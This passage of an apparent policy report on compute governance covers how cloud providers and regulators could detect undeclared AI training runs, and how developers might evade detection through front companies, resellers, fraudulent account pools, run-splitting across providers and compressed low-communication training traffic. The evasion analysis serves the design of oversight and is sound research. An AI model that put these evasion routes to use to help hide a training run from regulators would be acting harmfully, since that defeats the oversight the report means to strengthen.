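But these promises concern content, and all three companies already monitor the use of their machines for performance and security reasons. Amazon also reserves the right to investigate suspected breaches of its usage rules. A provider can probably notice a training run without breaking these promises, but it may need the customer's consent or a legal order to confirm the details.

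### Reinforcement learning

The line between training and inference is less clear in reinforcement learning, which is now a substantial part of the work on many leading models. The model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training then makes the better answers more likely. Only this last stage changes the model's parameters, while writing the answers is inference and can take most of the computation.

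If the same chips alternate between training and inference, the training update should still be detectable. Rahman and Tajdari tested training mixed with two to twenty times as much inference. Their first classifier's detection rate on this group of disguises was 52–60%, little better than chance, but the improved one reached 87–100% on variants it had not seen. Kimpson hid 188 training episodes, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among ordinary inference, and the monitor caught all of them with a typical delay of three seconds.

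Some systems write answers and update the model on separate chips, without synchronising the two. A classifier that looks only at the chips writing answers would correctly report inference, even though they are part of a training run. Traffic might reveal the training, since these chips send their answers to other chips instead of to users, and regularly receive new parameters in return. But there is still a serious gap, because Kimpson and colleagues' method doesn't cover training without synchronised steps, and none of the experiments appears to have tested reinforcement learning on a large language model.

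Reinforcement learning can also lead a provider to undercount training. If writing answers takes four fifths of a run of 10^26 FLOP, a provider that counts only the updates to the model will record 2 × 10^25. The draft agreement counts reinforcement learning as training, so a provider would need to know which of the customer's inference was part of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that rules may no longer be able to rely on the distinction between training and inference as models gain more of their ability from fine-tuning and from computation at the time of use. Total computation per customer would be a cruder measure, but a customer couldn't reduce it by relabelling the work.

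### Why a provider needs a register

Without reading any code or data, a provider can put an upper limit on how much a customer has computed, see which machines work together, and often tell that they are training a model. It can't tell from this whether the customer has declared the run to the authorities, because declaring a run doesn't change its power use or network traffic.

The declaration in Kimpson's experiment is a list of permitted workloads with a recording of each, and the detector's "undeclared" alarm means only that the chip is doing something else. The detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time during ordinary non-AI work because nobody had listed that work. It also depends on honest recordings. When 18 of the 340 five-second windows used to set the alarm threshold came from training, the detector missed one of the disguised runs completely. An inspector would therefore need to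 supervise the recording and occasionally test the detector with known training.

A customer can also tell its provider that it is training a large model but not report the run to the government. Suppose 300 customers tell their providers about such runs, and five of them have never reported theirs to the government. A perfect classifier would label all 300 as training, which the providers already knew. To find the five, someone has to compare the providers' customer lists with the official register of declared runs.

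Comparing a provider's records with the register works better if each entry gives the developer, the data centre, the number of chips, the dates and the expected FLOP. A provider whose records indicate 10^26 FLOP could then see that the customer had declared only 2 × 10^25. Names may still differ for innocent reasons, such as when the developer rented through a reseller.

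## Can a customer hide who it is?

To compare its records with a register of declared runs, a provider has to know who its customer really is. Proposed know-your-customer rules are modeled on those for American banks, which must identify each customer and its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it). Banks must also look more closely at risky customers, keep monitoring them, and report suspicious activity to the government.

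### What a provider would check

For customers near or above a computing threshold, Egan and Heim would have a cloud provider take roughly these steps:

1. Identity. The customer gives its company name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, directors and senior managers. The provider compares these with government registries at home and abroad.
2. Beneficial owners. The customer names them and gives their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers. An owner here is anyone who holds at least 25% of the company, directly or indirectly, or who exercises substantial control over it.
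3. Source of funds. If it isn't clear where the customer's money comes from, it may have to explain or lose access.
4. Intended use. The customer describes its project in general terms. If it plans to rent the chips on to others, the provider looks into them too.
5. Renewed checks. The provider looks again if the customer orders more than its project should need, or if a customer that declared inference appears to be training.

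The provider would also watch each customer's running total, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. The provider would report high-risk customers to the government. These would include customers on a sanctions list, those with strong ties to a country of concern, and those asking for far more computing power than the leading models need.

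The paperwork should be easy to get, because companies already keep it ready for their banks. Providers probably also run similar checks on large customers to make sure those customers will pay. Few customers would cross the threshold, so Egan and Heim suggest that government investigators could examine some of them directly. A customer's stated use is much harder to verify than its name.

American regulators didn't enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led banks to file sharply more reports, but it also led customers to become more evasive. Decades later the authorities were still struggling with shell companies, which have little or no business of their own and can hide who is behind them. Egan and Heim hoped that a planned American rule on disclosing owners would help, but expected determined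 AI developers to keep hiding their identities.

### True answers that mislead

A subsidiary can answer every question about its identity truthfully without mentioning its parent, because it is a real company with its own directors and address. For example, the name Apex Enterprise Solutions does not show that the company belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. A provider learns this only by tracing the company's owners, which is easy when the parent is open about the link.

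Tracing owners is less reliable when ownership is divided. If five investors hold 20% each, none reaches the 25% threshold. The provider then has to find out whether one of them exercises substantial control, which is harder to determine from a company register than the size of a shareholding.

A front company secretly takes direction from someone other than its official owners, but its documents may all be genuine. Its funding is probably the best clue. A two-year-old company with no products and few staff would have trouble explaining where it got $29 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP, or why it needs 1,300 of the best chips. A run of 10^24 FLOP, at about $3 million, would be much easier to explain.

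If the developer rents through a reseller, the provider checks the reseller, which may pass every check. Egan and Heim therefore include questions about anyone the customer sublets the chips to, but the provider still depends on the reseller for the answers. If there are two resellers in a row, the provider depends on the first to question the second properly.

### Chinese companies renting chips abroad

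Rentals of restricted Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia give some evidence of how much operators know about their customers, though much of that evidence comes from newspaper investigations and officials' unproven suspicions.

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips operated by a company in Jakarta. The Wall Street Journal traced their route, as reported in PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley, and Aivres sold them in 32 racks to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Indosat reportedly bought the servers after it had secured INF Tech as a client, which would mean it knew who its customer was.

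According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, lawyers considered the arrangement completely legal, even though Inspur, a Chinese firm that the United States had blacklisted in 2023, owned one third of Aivres's parent company. An ownership check could have found that stake, but no rule prohibited the arrangement because of it. At 40% utilisation, 2,300 such chips could perform about 1.8 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, enough for a large training run, though the reports don't establish that INF Tech carried one out.

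ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned a much larger deployment in Malaysia with the Southeast Asian firm Aolani Cloud. It would use about 500 Blackwell systems with some 36,000 B200 chips in total, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, which cites another Wall Street Journal report. In 100 days, those chips could perform about 2.8 × 10^26 operations. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports that Aolani had been renting H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025 and that Nvidia had no objection to the new deal.

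ByteDance did not need to deceive Aolani, its cloud provider. TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026) explained that American rules at the time restricted where the chips could be shipped but not necessarily who could use them remotely. It was harder to tell who was behind Aolani than who its customer was. Aolani dates only from late 2023 and has a holding structure in the Cayman Islands, and Tom's Hardware thought it highly likely that its main business was serving ByteDance. A rule requiring cloud firms to check their customers would have identified ByteDance at once, but not who was behind Aolani, so small cloud firms would have to be checked too, perhaps by the companies that sell them chips.

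The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is less clear. Nvidia made it an official cloud partner in November 2023, and American authorities began investigating it the following year, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026), a Reuters report. In June 2025 officials inspected the company and questioned its chief executive, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into possible export violations, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

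On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, along with Megaspeed's Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex. The department cited a significant risk that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips to unauthorised users. Nobody has so far found that Megaspeed broke the rules, and the company maintains that its business is lawful. It has hired an American law firm to count its chips and examine its export compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

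Several of the warning signs were ones that KYC checks should pick up:

- Ownership. The chief executive controlled Megaspeed until late 2023, when she transferred her ownership to Swiftdata, another company registered in Singapore. Anyone who had checked the owner that autumn would soon have needed to check again. In October 2025 the American senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to investigate, among other things, the company's "suspicious ownership".
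- Premises. Megaspeed's registered office showed no sign of activity when The Straits Times visited in October 2025, according to Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*. The company had seven subsidiaries in five other countries.
- Capacity. American officials noticed that Megaspeed had imported a quantity of chips that didn't match the data centres it had disclosed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*.
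- Money. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia. The same person called such prepayments common in the industry.

If the account of the prepayment is right, Megaspeed knew it was dealing with an Alibaba subsidiary. The New York Times had already reported that chips Megaspeed sent to Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to serve customers in China remotely, as Cherney of Reuters noted. Such remote use was legal then, so any deception was more likely aimed at the hardware suppliers. Singapore is investigating Megaspeed over possible false declarations in server purchases, among other suspected offences. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips.

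Other investigations point to intermediaries. A Chinese national facing fraud charges in Singapore allegedly helped build a network that supplied computing capacity to Chinese customers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese National Linked To Nvidia Chip Network* (2026). Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) described how servers can pass through several companies before they reach a data centre. It also reported that Singapore opened its fraud investigation after an anonymous tip-off.

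On the public record, the operators Indosat and Aolani apparently knew who their customers were, and Megaspeed probably did too. But these cases don't show that operators are hard to fool, because the customers had little reason to lie while remote use was legal, and a customer that hid its identity successfully would not appear in news reports. The customers have had more reason to hide since mid-November 2026, when the United States tightened its restrictions on remote access from Singapore and some neighbouring countries.

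### Thousands of small accounts

False identities are common where customers buy AI services in small amounts. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to its Claude models in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of getting around this ban with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It alleged that they had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of about 670 per account, to train their own models, a practice known as distillation.

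The developers bought much of this access through resellers, which ran large pools of accounts on Anthropic's service and on other companies' cloud platforms. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, the reseller opened another.

The numbers grew during 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba. At the peak, over 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day. When Anthropic closed a pool of almost 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from two other Chinese companies. In an earlier letter to American lawmakers, Anthropic had counted more than 25,000 fraudulent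 accounts in about six weeks, as Lawfare reported.

Checks at sign-up evidently failed many thousands of times. Anthropic found the networks later by looking for links between supposedly unrelated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Other AI companies and cloud firms had seen some of the same operators on their platforms, which helped confirm who they were. Anthropic could also study the requests, but a cloud provider that rents out chips doesn't normally see its customers' data, so it would have less evidence.

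These methods are harder to use for a reserved cluster. Provider staff seldom meet the holder of a small account, but a customer negotiating for a cluster would have to keep up a false identity in front of many people. The customer would also have to keep it up for longer. In one case that Anthropic investigated, criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks, while a frontier training run takes about 100 days, after months of negotiation.

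The biggest difference is that when the provider discovers a false identity, a reseller loses one of many accounts, while a developer's whole training run stops. Suppose each false identity has a 5% chance of exposure every month. A reseller with 20,000 accounts loses about 1,000 a month, replaces them and keeps working. A developer that has rented one cluster for a year under a false name has only a 54% chance (0.95^12) of reaching the end. It could save a copy of the partly trained model elsewhere, but it would need another cluster and another convincing identity to continue.

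Small accounts for an AI service are also easy to combine, because each answer from Claude is useful by itself, whichever account collected it. Chips rented through thousands of small accounts, however, would probably lack the fast links that ordinary training needs.

### Disguises that need an accomplice

The table compares how well the main disguises would work against a provider that runs all five checks. The judgements about clusters are inferences from how such contracts work, because no known case has tested them.

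| Disguise | Small accounts | Reserved cluster of 1,000 chips or more |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or stolen identity | Often works | Unlikely to survive the negotiations and payment |
| Subsidiary under another name | Often works | Fails if the provider traces the owners |
| Front company with a hidden owner | Often works | Possible if its business and money look plausible |
| True name, false account of the work | Works | Passes the identity checks, but measurements may expose it |
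| Reseller | Works | Can deceive the owner of the data centre, usually with the reseller's help |

A front company is the only one of these methods that could hide a developer's identity from a careful provider without help from anyone in the cloud business. It would need a believable reason to rent the chips, a source for tens of millions of dollars, and engineers who could discuss the cluster's design. An established company in another industry could meet these conditions more easily than a new one. But some of its managers would have to know about the arrangement, so the developer would still need accomplices who could report it.

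A well-known AI company that leaves a training run out of its reports to the government doesn't need to hide its identity, and KYC rules alone can't stop it. A false identity is mainly useful to a developer that isn't allowed to rent the chips or whose name would attract immediate attention.

A large cloud firm has little reason to suspect a reseller, which has an obvious use for thousands of chips. The reseller is likely to know more about who is using them. If it rents 1,300 Blackwell chips to one client for several months, that client may well be its largest, and its managers have to negotiate the contract and collect payment. Unless a front company has deceived them, they either know who the client is or have deliberately avoided finding out.

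The hyperscaler can still test what the reseller tells it. Suppose the reseller claims that the 1,300 chips serve 40 separate clients. If network traffic shows that nearly all the chips are exchanging data in a single job, the claim is probably false. The hyperscaler can then demand the client's name or end the contract.

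## Can a run be split so that no provider recognises it?

A developer that rents under its own name can still hide the size of a training run by splitting it among providers, so that each hosts a piece too small to report. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a large bank deposit to stay under a reporting limit. Seferis and Fist argue that regulators could probably detect it, mostly with records that cloud providers already keep. Their argument depends partly on how well separate sites can train one model together, and methods for this have improved a great deal since the experiments they cite.

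### Three kinds of structuring

Seferis and Fist sort the possibilities into three groups:

- Work divided over time. The developer trains on one account or provider, saves the half-trained model and continues on another. The training itself hardly changes, which makes this the simplest and cheapest kind.
- Work divided over sites. Several accounts or providers train copies of the same model at the same time, each on different data, and regularly combine what the copies have learned.
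- Disguised work. The customer adds activity that makes training look like something else, such as serving a chatbot or forecasting the weather.

### The proposed checks

Their method has two algorithms. One checks each job and picks out those that could belong to a large training run. The other checks each customer by adding up the jobs picked out for that customer.

For the job check, the provider asks what the job is for. It also looks up how many operations the rented chips could perform in total, how many they perform per second, and how fast the links between the machines are. It then applies these rules:

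1. If the customer declares training, the job counts as training.
2. If all three numbers exceed their thresholds, the job counts as training whatever the customer declared.
3. If only one or two do, the job counts as potentially training.
4. If none does, the job counts as not training.

The customer check goes through every period between the start of the customer's earliest job and the end of its latest. For each period, whoever runs the check:

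1. collects the jobs that the job check flagged;
2. adds up the computation in jobs that followed one another;
3. adds up the computation in jobs that ran side by side and exchanged more than a set amount of data;
4. adds up combinations of the two;
5. marks the customer for inspection if any total exceeds the legal threshold, or if the work was done faster than a set speed.

| Quantity | Where Seferis and Fist would set the threshold |
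|---|---|
| Computation in one job | 10^24 FLOP, if the law requires reports at 10^26 |
| Computation by one customer | The legal threshold itself |
| Operations per second | Too slow to train a frontier model in less than three to four years |
| Speed of links between machines | The speed of the best links between AI chips |
| Data exchanged between jobs | The size of a frontier model times the number of updates in a run, reduced by a few orders of magnitude |

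The job check uses a threshold 100 times lower than the law's because the pieces of a divided run add up. If it covered only jobs above 10^26 FLOP, a customer could run ten jobs of 2 × 10^25 and none of them would reach the customer check. With a threshold of 10^24, the customer would have to split a run of 10^26 FLOP into more than 100 pieces to keep each one below it. Many of those pieces would still be flagged, because exceeding any one threshold is enough and most modern AI clusters have fast links regardless of how the customer uses them.

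The speed limit stops a developer from hiding a run by dividing it over time. Spreading 10^26 FLOP over three years requires about 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 2,700 H100s in practice. Suppose a developer trains on 29,000 H100s and moves to a new provider every ten days. Each provider hosts only 10^25 FLOP, but the cluster runs about eleven times faster than the limit. If the developer rents few enough chips to stay under the limit, the run takes three years.

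Moving that often would also be very expensive, because contracts usually run for at least six months. Ten such contracts would cost about $3.5 billion at $2.74 per chip-hour, compared with $190 million for the training itself, unless the developer could use or sublet the leftover months.

Seferis and Fist argue that disguises fail because a customer can add fake traffic but can't remove the computation that training requires. The job check therefore relies mainly on a job's size, so it would also count the inference in reinforcement learning that a classifier can miss.

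Splitting a run across sites is harder to detect, because each provider hosts a smaller and slower cluster and only the traffic between sites connects the pieces. Ordinary training combines the corrections from every copy of the model after each step. Seferis and Fist considered methods that cut this traffic about 500-fold, but expected the remaining traffic to be large and regular enough to recognise, especially since a normal training run exchanges almost nothing with the outside world.

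Seferis and Fist concede that their method fails if the sites can train almost independently. This might be possible with a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many specialised parts. Researchers have trained such parts separately and joined them at the end, but not at anything like frontier scale. If that worked at frontier scale, Seferis and Fist think regulators might need chips whose computations can be verified.

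### What the checks depend on

Seferis and Fist reason from assumptions about what providers can measure. They didn't run the checks on real cloud records, so nobody knows how often the checks would miss a split run or flag an honest customer. They also point out that the public datasets of cloud jobs don't resemble frontier training.

The customer check adds up the jobs run under one customer identity. If a developer rents through four front companies, the check treats it as four customers, each with a quarter of the work. It can combine them only after KYC checks have traced all four to the same owner. To protect privacy, Seferis and Fist would let providers report customers by an identifier instead of a legal name. This works only if the identifier is tied to the beneficial owner instead of the account and is the same at every provider.

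A regulator could reduce this dependence by also grouping jobs that exchange a lot of data, no matter who pays for them. The customer check doesn't do this as written, but grouping jobs this way would require most of the same measurements.

Detecting a split run also requires someone to see the reports from every provider. A customer that uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP at each of two providers stays under a 10^26 threshold at both, even though its total is 1.2 × 10^26. Seferis and Fist describe the sharing of these reports as only partially implemented. They think the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a common body and procedure, although providers could start exchanging reports voluntarily. Until all the relevant countries take part, a developer can run part of the training in a country where no one reports it.

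Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. They think a provider might detect a divided run from how much data a cluster exchanges and with which internet addresses, but that this will be difficult unless providers share information. They also found that work on KYC schemes and workload monitoring was progressing too slowly to keep up with the risk.

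The low threshold for single jobs covers many more customers. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s. Together, they could complete about 54,000 jobs of 10^24 FLOP every 100 days, or about 540 jobs of 10^26 FLOP. The real number of 10^24 FLOP jobs is much lower because a few AI labs use a large share of the chips for far bigger jobs.

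Even so, this weakens one of Seferis and Fist's assumptions. They accept frequent false alarms because few companies can afford frontier training, but a job of 10^24 FLOP costs only about $1.9 million. The customer check also adds up successive jobs without establishing that one continued another. A company that trained dozens of unrelated models could therefore exceed the threshold honestly. In practice the check might produce little more than a list of the largest customers, which an inspector would have to compare with the register of declared runs.

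### Low-communication training since 2024

Seferis and Fist cite experiments from 2023 and 2024 with models of up to 1 billion parameters, trained on four servers of eight chips each. The experiments used DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), in which each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps without contacting the others. The sites then share the changes in their parameters, average them, and continue from the resulting model.

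Several groups have since trained much larger models in related ways. In June 2025, *Import AI 418* (Clark, 2025) reported a distributed run with 100 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run over ordinary internet connections whose contributors could join and leave freely. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that divided the model itself among volunteers, mostly with consumer graphics cards, so that no participant ever held all of it. The start-up Macrocosmos also divided the model in its Orion-100B run, according to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*.

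| Run | Parameters | Total computation | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 14 sites with 8 H100s each |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | About 20 sites with at least 8 B200s each |
| Pluralis-8B, trained with Agora (2026) | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 330 contributors over 40 days |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | At most 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP per 100 days | 48 A100s in five American data centres |

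The figure for Orion-100B is what 48 of Nvidia's older A100 chips could do at peak speed. A model can have many parameters and still receive little training, so the parameter counts make these runs look closer to the frontier than they are. Covenant-72B used the most computation, about 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP. That is nearly half of 10^24 FLOP, the level above which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would forbid training.

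Dividing the work didn't ruin the results. Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with Llama-2-70B, a model of similar size that Meta trained conventionally in 2023 on almost twice as much text. Covenant-72B did better on two of seven tests and somewhat worse on the other five. During training, its chips were computing about 94.5% of the time and mainly exchanging data for the rest. Training Pluralis-8B was 63% as efficient as using a conventional H100 cluster, even though contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times.

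Google has tested the approach between its own data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2–5 gigabits per second, speeds that existing connections between data centres can roughly provide. The accompanying paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), found that models of up to 9 billion parameters did about as well as conventionally trained ones. The run also continued when whole sites dropped out and could combine different generations of chips.

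Epoch AI judged at the end of 2025 that training at frontier scale over the internet was technically feasible but unlikely this decade. The largest runs trained over the internet used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models. Their computation was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, and would take about five and a half years to catch up if both trends held.

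Epoch AI's main doubt was whether volunteers and small companies could assemble enough chips. A developer with several hundred million dollars could rent them, so the forecast is less reassuring about covert training than it first appears. However, no group has shown that the methods work at 10^26 FLOP, and performance declines as the number of sites grows. Using eight sites instead of one reduces performance about as much as losing a third of the computation. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that a run over 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a conventional one.

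Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, is more worried. Rahman, who works at the institute that published the draft agreement, built a simulator to test whether a developer could evade the agreement by using many small, scattered sites. In the simulations, developers could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold, and exceeding the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP took less than $2 million of hardware.

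The larger simulated runs were very wasteful. A run of 10^26 FLOP over such small sites needed $3.8 billion of hardware and produced a model only as good as one trained conventionally with about a fifth of the computation. Rahman's estimates come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, and the simulator extrapolates from them to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. The result for 10^24 FLOP is therefore much more reliable than the result for 10^26.

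### What the traffic would look like

A full copy of a model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, is 2 terabytes. If each training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange data every 500 steps, an exchange happens every 5,000 seconds, or 1,728 times in 100 days. At 2 terabytes per exchange, each site sends about 3,500 terabytes (3.5 petabytes) over that period.

Lidin and colleagues compressed their exchanges much further. Each site sent only the most important changes, about one number in 64, and stored the others so it could include them later. This made each exchange more than 146 times smaller than sending every change as a 4-byte number. With the same compression, the trillion-parameter model would need about 27 gigabytes per exchange instead of 2 terabytes.

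| Method | Sent per exchange | Sent per site in 100 days | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange after every step | 2 terabytes | 1.7 million terabytes | 1,600 gigabits per second |
| Exchange every 5,000 seconds | 2 terabytes | 3,500 terabytes | 3.2 gigabits per second |
| The same, compressed as in Covenant-72B | 27 gigabytes | 47 terabytes | 0.04 gigabits per second |

Conventional training across rented sites is impractical because it would need a dedicated fibre network. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical one linking 23 data centres with 4,800 kilometres of cable. A customer could hardly hide such a network from the companies that own the data centres.

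A provider that was looking would notice a site sending 3,500 terabytes. The site would send a 2-terabyte burst about every 83 minutes for months, and each burst would use 53 gigabits per second if it lasted five minutes. The provider's own measurements would also show that the chips were training. Seferis and Fist point out that this combination is unusual.

The compressed traffic is much less conspicuous. It averages about 44 megabits per second, which is below the 57 megabits per second that Rahman gives as the average upload speed of an American internet connection. Each site would receive more than it sent, because it has to download the changes from all the others. With ten sites, each would receive about 425 terabytes in 100 days, which is still unremarkable for a data centre.

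Whether Seferis and Fist's data threshold would catch this depends on what "a few orders of magnitude" means. Ordinary training would send 1.7 million terabytes, so if it means a thousandfold reduction, the threshold is about 1,700 terabytes. The uncompressed exchange is about twice that, but the compressed one is 37 times smaller than the threshold. To catch it, a regulator would have to lower the threshold to below 47 terabytes, which a great deal of innocent traffic would also exceed. The right level also keeps changing. *SPICE* (2026), published in November, found that sites with slow connections train better when each sends less data to more of the others.

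Plenty of honest customers would produce similar traffic:

- A company that backs up a finished model of this size to another region every night sends 200 terabytes in 100 days, over four times as much as the compressed training run.
- A chatbot service regularly sends new versions of its model to the data centres that serve users.
- Film studios, laboratories and online shops copy large archives between regions, often on a fixed schedule.
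- An AI lab may train one model across several data centres and declare it. Google did this across nearby buildings for Gemini 2.5, and Nvidia has tested it with a 340-billion-parameter model and two sites 1,000 kilometres apart, according to Epoch AI.

The timing of traffic between sites is less useful for detecting a split run than Seferis and Fist hoped. They expected exchanges at regular intervals to form a recognisable pattern. But in Google's newer method, the sites exchange a small part of the model at every step, which produces a steady flow instead of bursts. Kryś and colleagues add that a developer could probably vary the intervals. Rahman rates traffic monitoring by internet companies as a very weak countermeasure.

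A provider may not see a connection to another AI cluster. In the Covenant-72B run, each site uploaded its model updates to a commercial storage service and downloaded the other sites' updates from there. To each site's host, this looks like a customer using online storage. But the storage company has records of every account that wrote to or read from the same files, and an investigator who knew about one site could use those records to find the rest.

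These difficulties concern only the link between sites. Splitting a run doesn't change what the chips do between exchanges, so each provider could still recognise training by the methods it would use on any other job. But it can't tell from its own records whether the job is a modest training run or part of a much larger one.

### Fewer accomplices or more witnesses

A developer can make each piece less conspicuous by using more sites, but this raises the total cost. The table applies Epoch AI's extrapolation to a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s, at $2.74 per GPU-hour. The figures are rough, since no one has attempted such a run.

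| Sites | H100s per site | Computation per site | Total rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29,000 | 10^26 FLOP | $190 million |
| 10 | 4,500 | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP | $300 million |
| 100 | 710 | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | $470 million |
| 300 | 290 | 10^24 FLOP | $580 million |

With ten sites, each provider still has a customer paying about $30 million for thousands of linked chips, and very probably knows that the customer is training a model. But the customer can use its real name and truthfully describe a training run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, far below the reporting threshold. This is the clearest case in which splitting a run removes the need for an accomplice. If providers don't share reports, the customer doesn't need any of the ten to help, or even to tell them a serious lie.

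Shared reports would change this, because anyone who added up the ten entries under one owner would get 1.6 × 10^26. To avoid that, the developer would need a different front company at most of the sites, each with managers who know at least part of the truth. It would then have several accomplices at front companies instead of one at a cloud firm. A reseller that supplied some of the sites would be in much the same position as those managers.

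With 300 sites, each order is small enough to look ordinary, but there may not be enough providers to use a different one for each site. Sarı's price index covers only 75 providers. The developer would have to place several orders with the same provider under different names, and the provider could connect the accounts through shared payment methods or traffic between them.

More sites also mean more chances of discovery. If each provider independently had a 5% chance of working out what was happening and reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 40% with ten providers and over 99% with 100. The chance per provider probably falls as the pieces get smaller, so these figures overstate the risk for very small sites. Rahman argues that a hidden network of hundreds of sites needs many people to buy, install and maintain the hardware, any of whom could report it. This applies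 best to a developer that owns its chips, because on rented chips the provider's technicians do most of this work and needn't know anything about the run.

Splitting does protect the developer against losing a site, because a run that uses Google's newer method could continue at the others. A provider that quietly closes a suspicious account may therefore achieve very little. It would do much more good by preserving its records and telling an authority, which could use the storage accounts and payments to find the other sites. Rahman recommends that inspectors coordinate visits across the suspected network instead of checking one site at a time.

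A low legal limit makes splitting much easier. A run at the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP is a small order even at one site, and in the Covenant-72B run about 20 small sites trained together at almost half that scale. Each of those sites had the computing power of about 18 H100s, barely above the 16 at which the draft would require registration. Rahman proposes that the registration rule also count the chips' memory, because some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed and can hold a larger model while staying under the registration threshold. Rahman estimates that an evader would then need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality.

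A provider that rents out two or three servers for such a run has almost no chance of recognising it, and therefore has nothing to confess. The people who could report it are the developer's own staff and anyone who let the developer use their name.

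## What must cloud firms check and report under current law?

American law doesn't require cloud firms, even the hyperscalers, to identify their customers as banks must. They collect names, addresses and payment details largely for their own purposes. Sanctions law does forbid American companies to deal with people and firms on government lists, or with companies at least half owned by listed parties, so a careful provider checks its customers and their owners against the lists. A customer that passes this check can usually rent any number of chips in the United States without saying what they are for.

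### American rules before November 2026

For years, US export rules did not cover rented computing. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, advised that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud was outside its rules. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Wiley. The bureau also didn't count it as an export when foreign users ran a program on an American server but couldn't download it. A supplier therefore needed a licence to ship an H100 chip to Shanghai, but a data centre in Singapore could rent the same chip to a company in Shanghai without one.

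The bureau qualified this in May 2025, warning that a provider might need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer was training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that came closer than any other US measure to making cloud firms report training. American providers and, through them, their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and its beneficial owners, and certify each year that they were doing so. A provider that knew a foreign customer was training a large model that could be used in cyberattacks would have had 15 days to report it. The report would have included the customer's identity and the training run's estimated number of operations, start and end dates, and chip type.

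That proposal appears never to have become a final rule. It rested on two presidential orders. President Trump revoked the October 2023 order, which supported the training reports, on his first day back in office in January 2025. The January 2021 order, which supports the identity checks, still seems to be in force, so the department could probably revive those checks more easily. Even if adopted in full, the proposal would not have covered an American developer hiding a training run from its own government, because it applied only to foreign customers.

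California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required operators of very large clusters to ask whether a customer, foreign or domestic, meant to train a model covered by the bill. Operators would also have had to keep records of the answer and be able to shut the customer's work down. The governor vetoed the bill that September, and SB 53, which California passed a year later, places its duties on developers.

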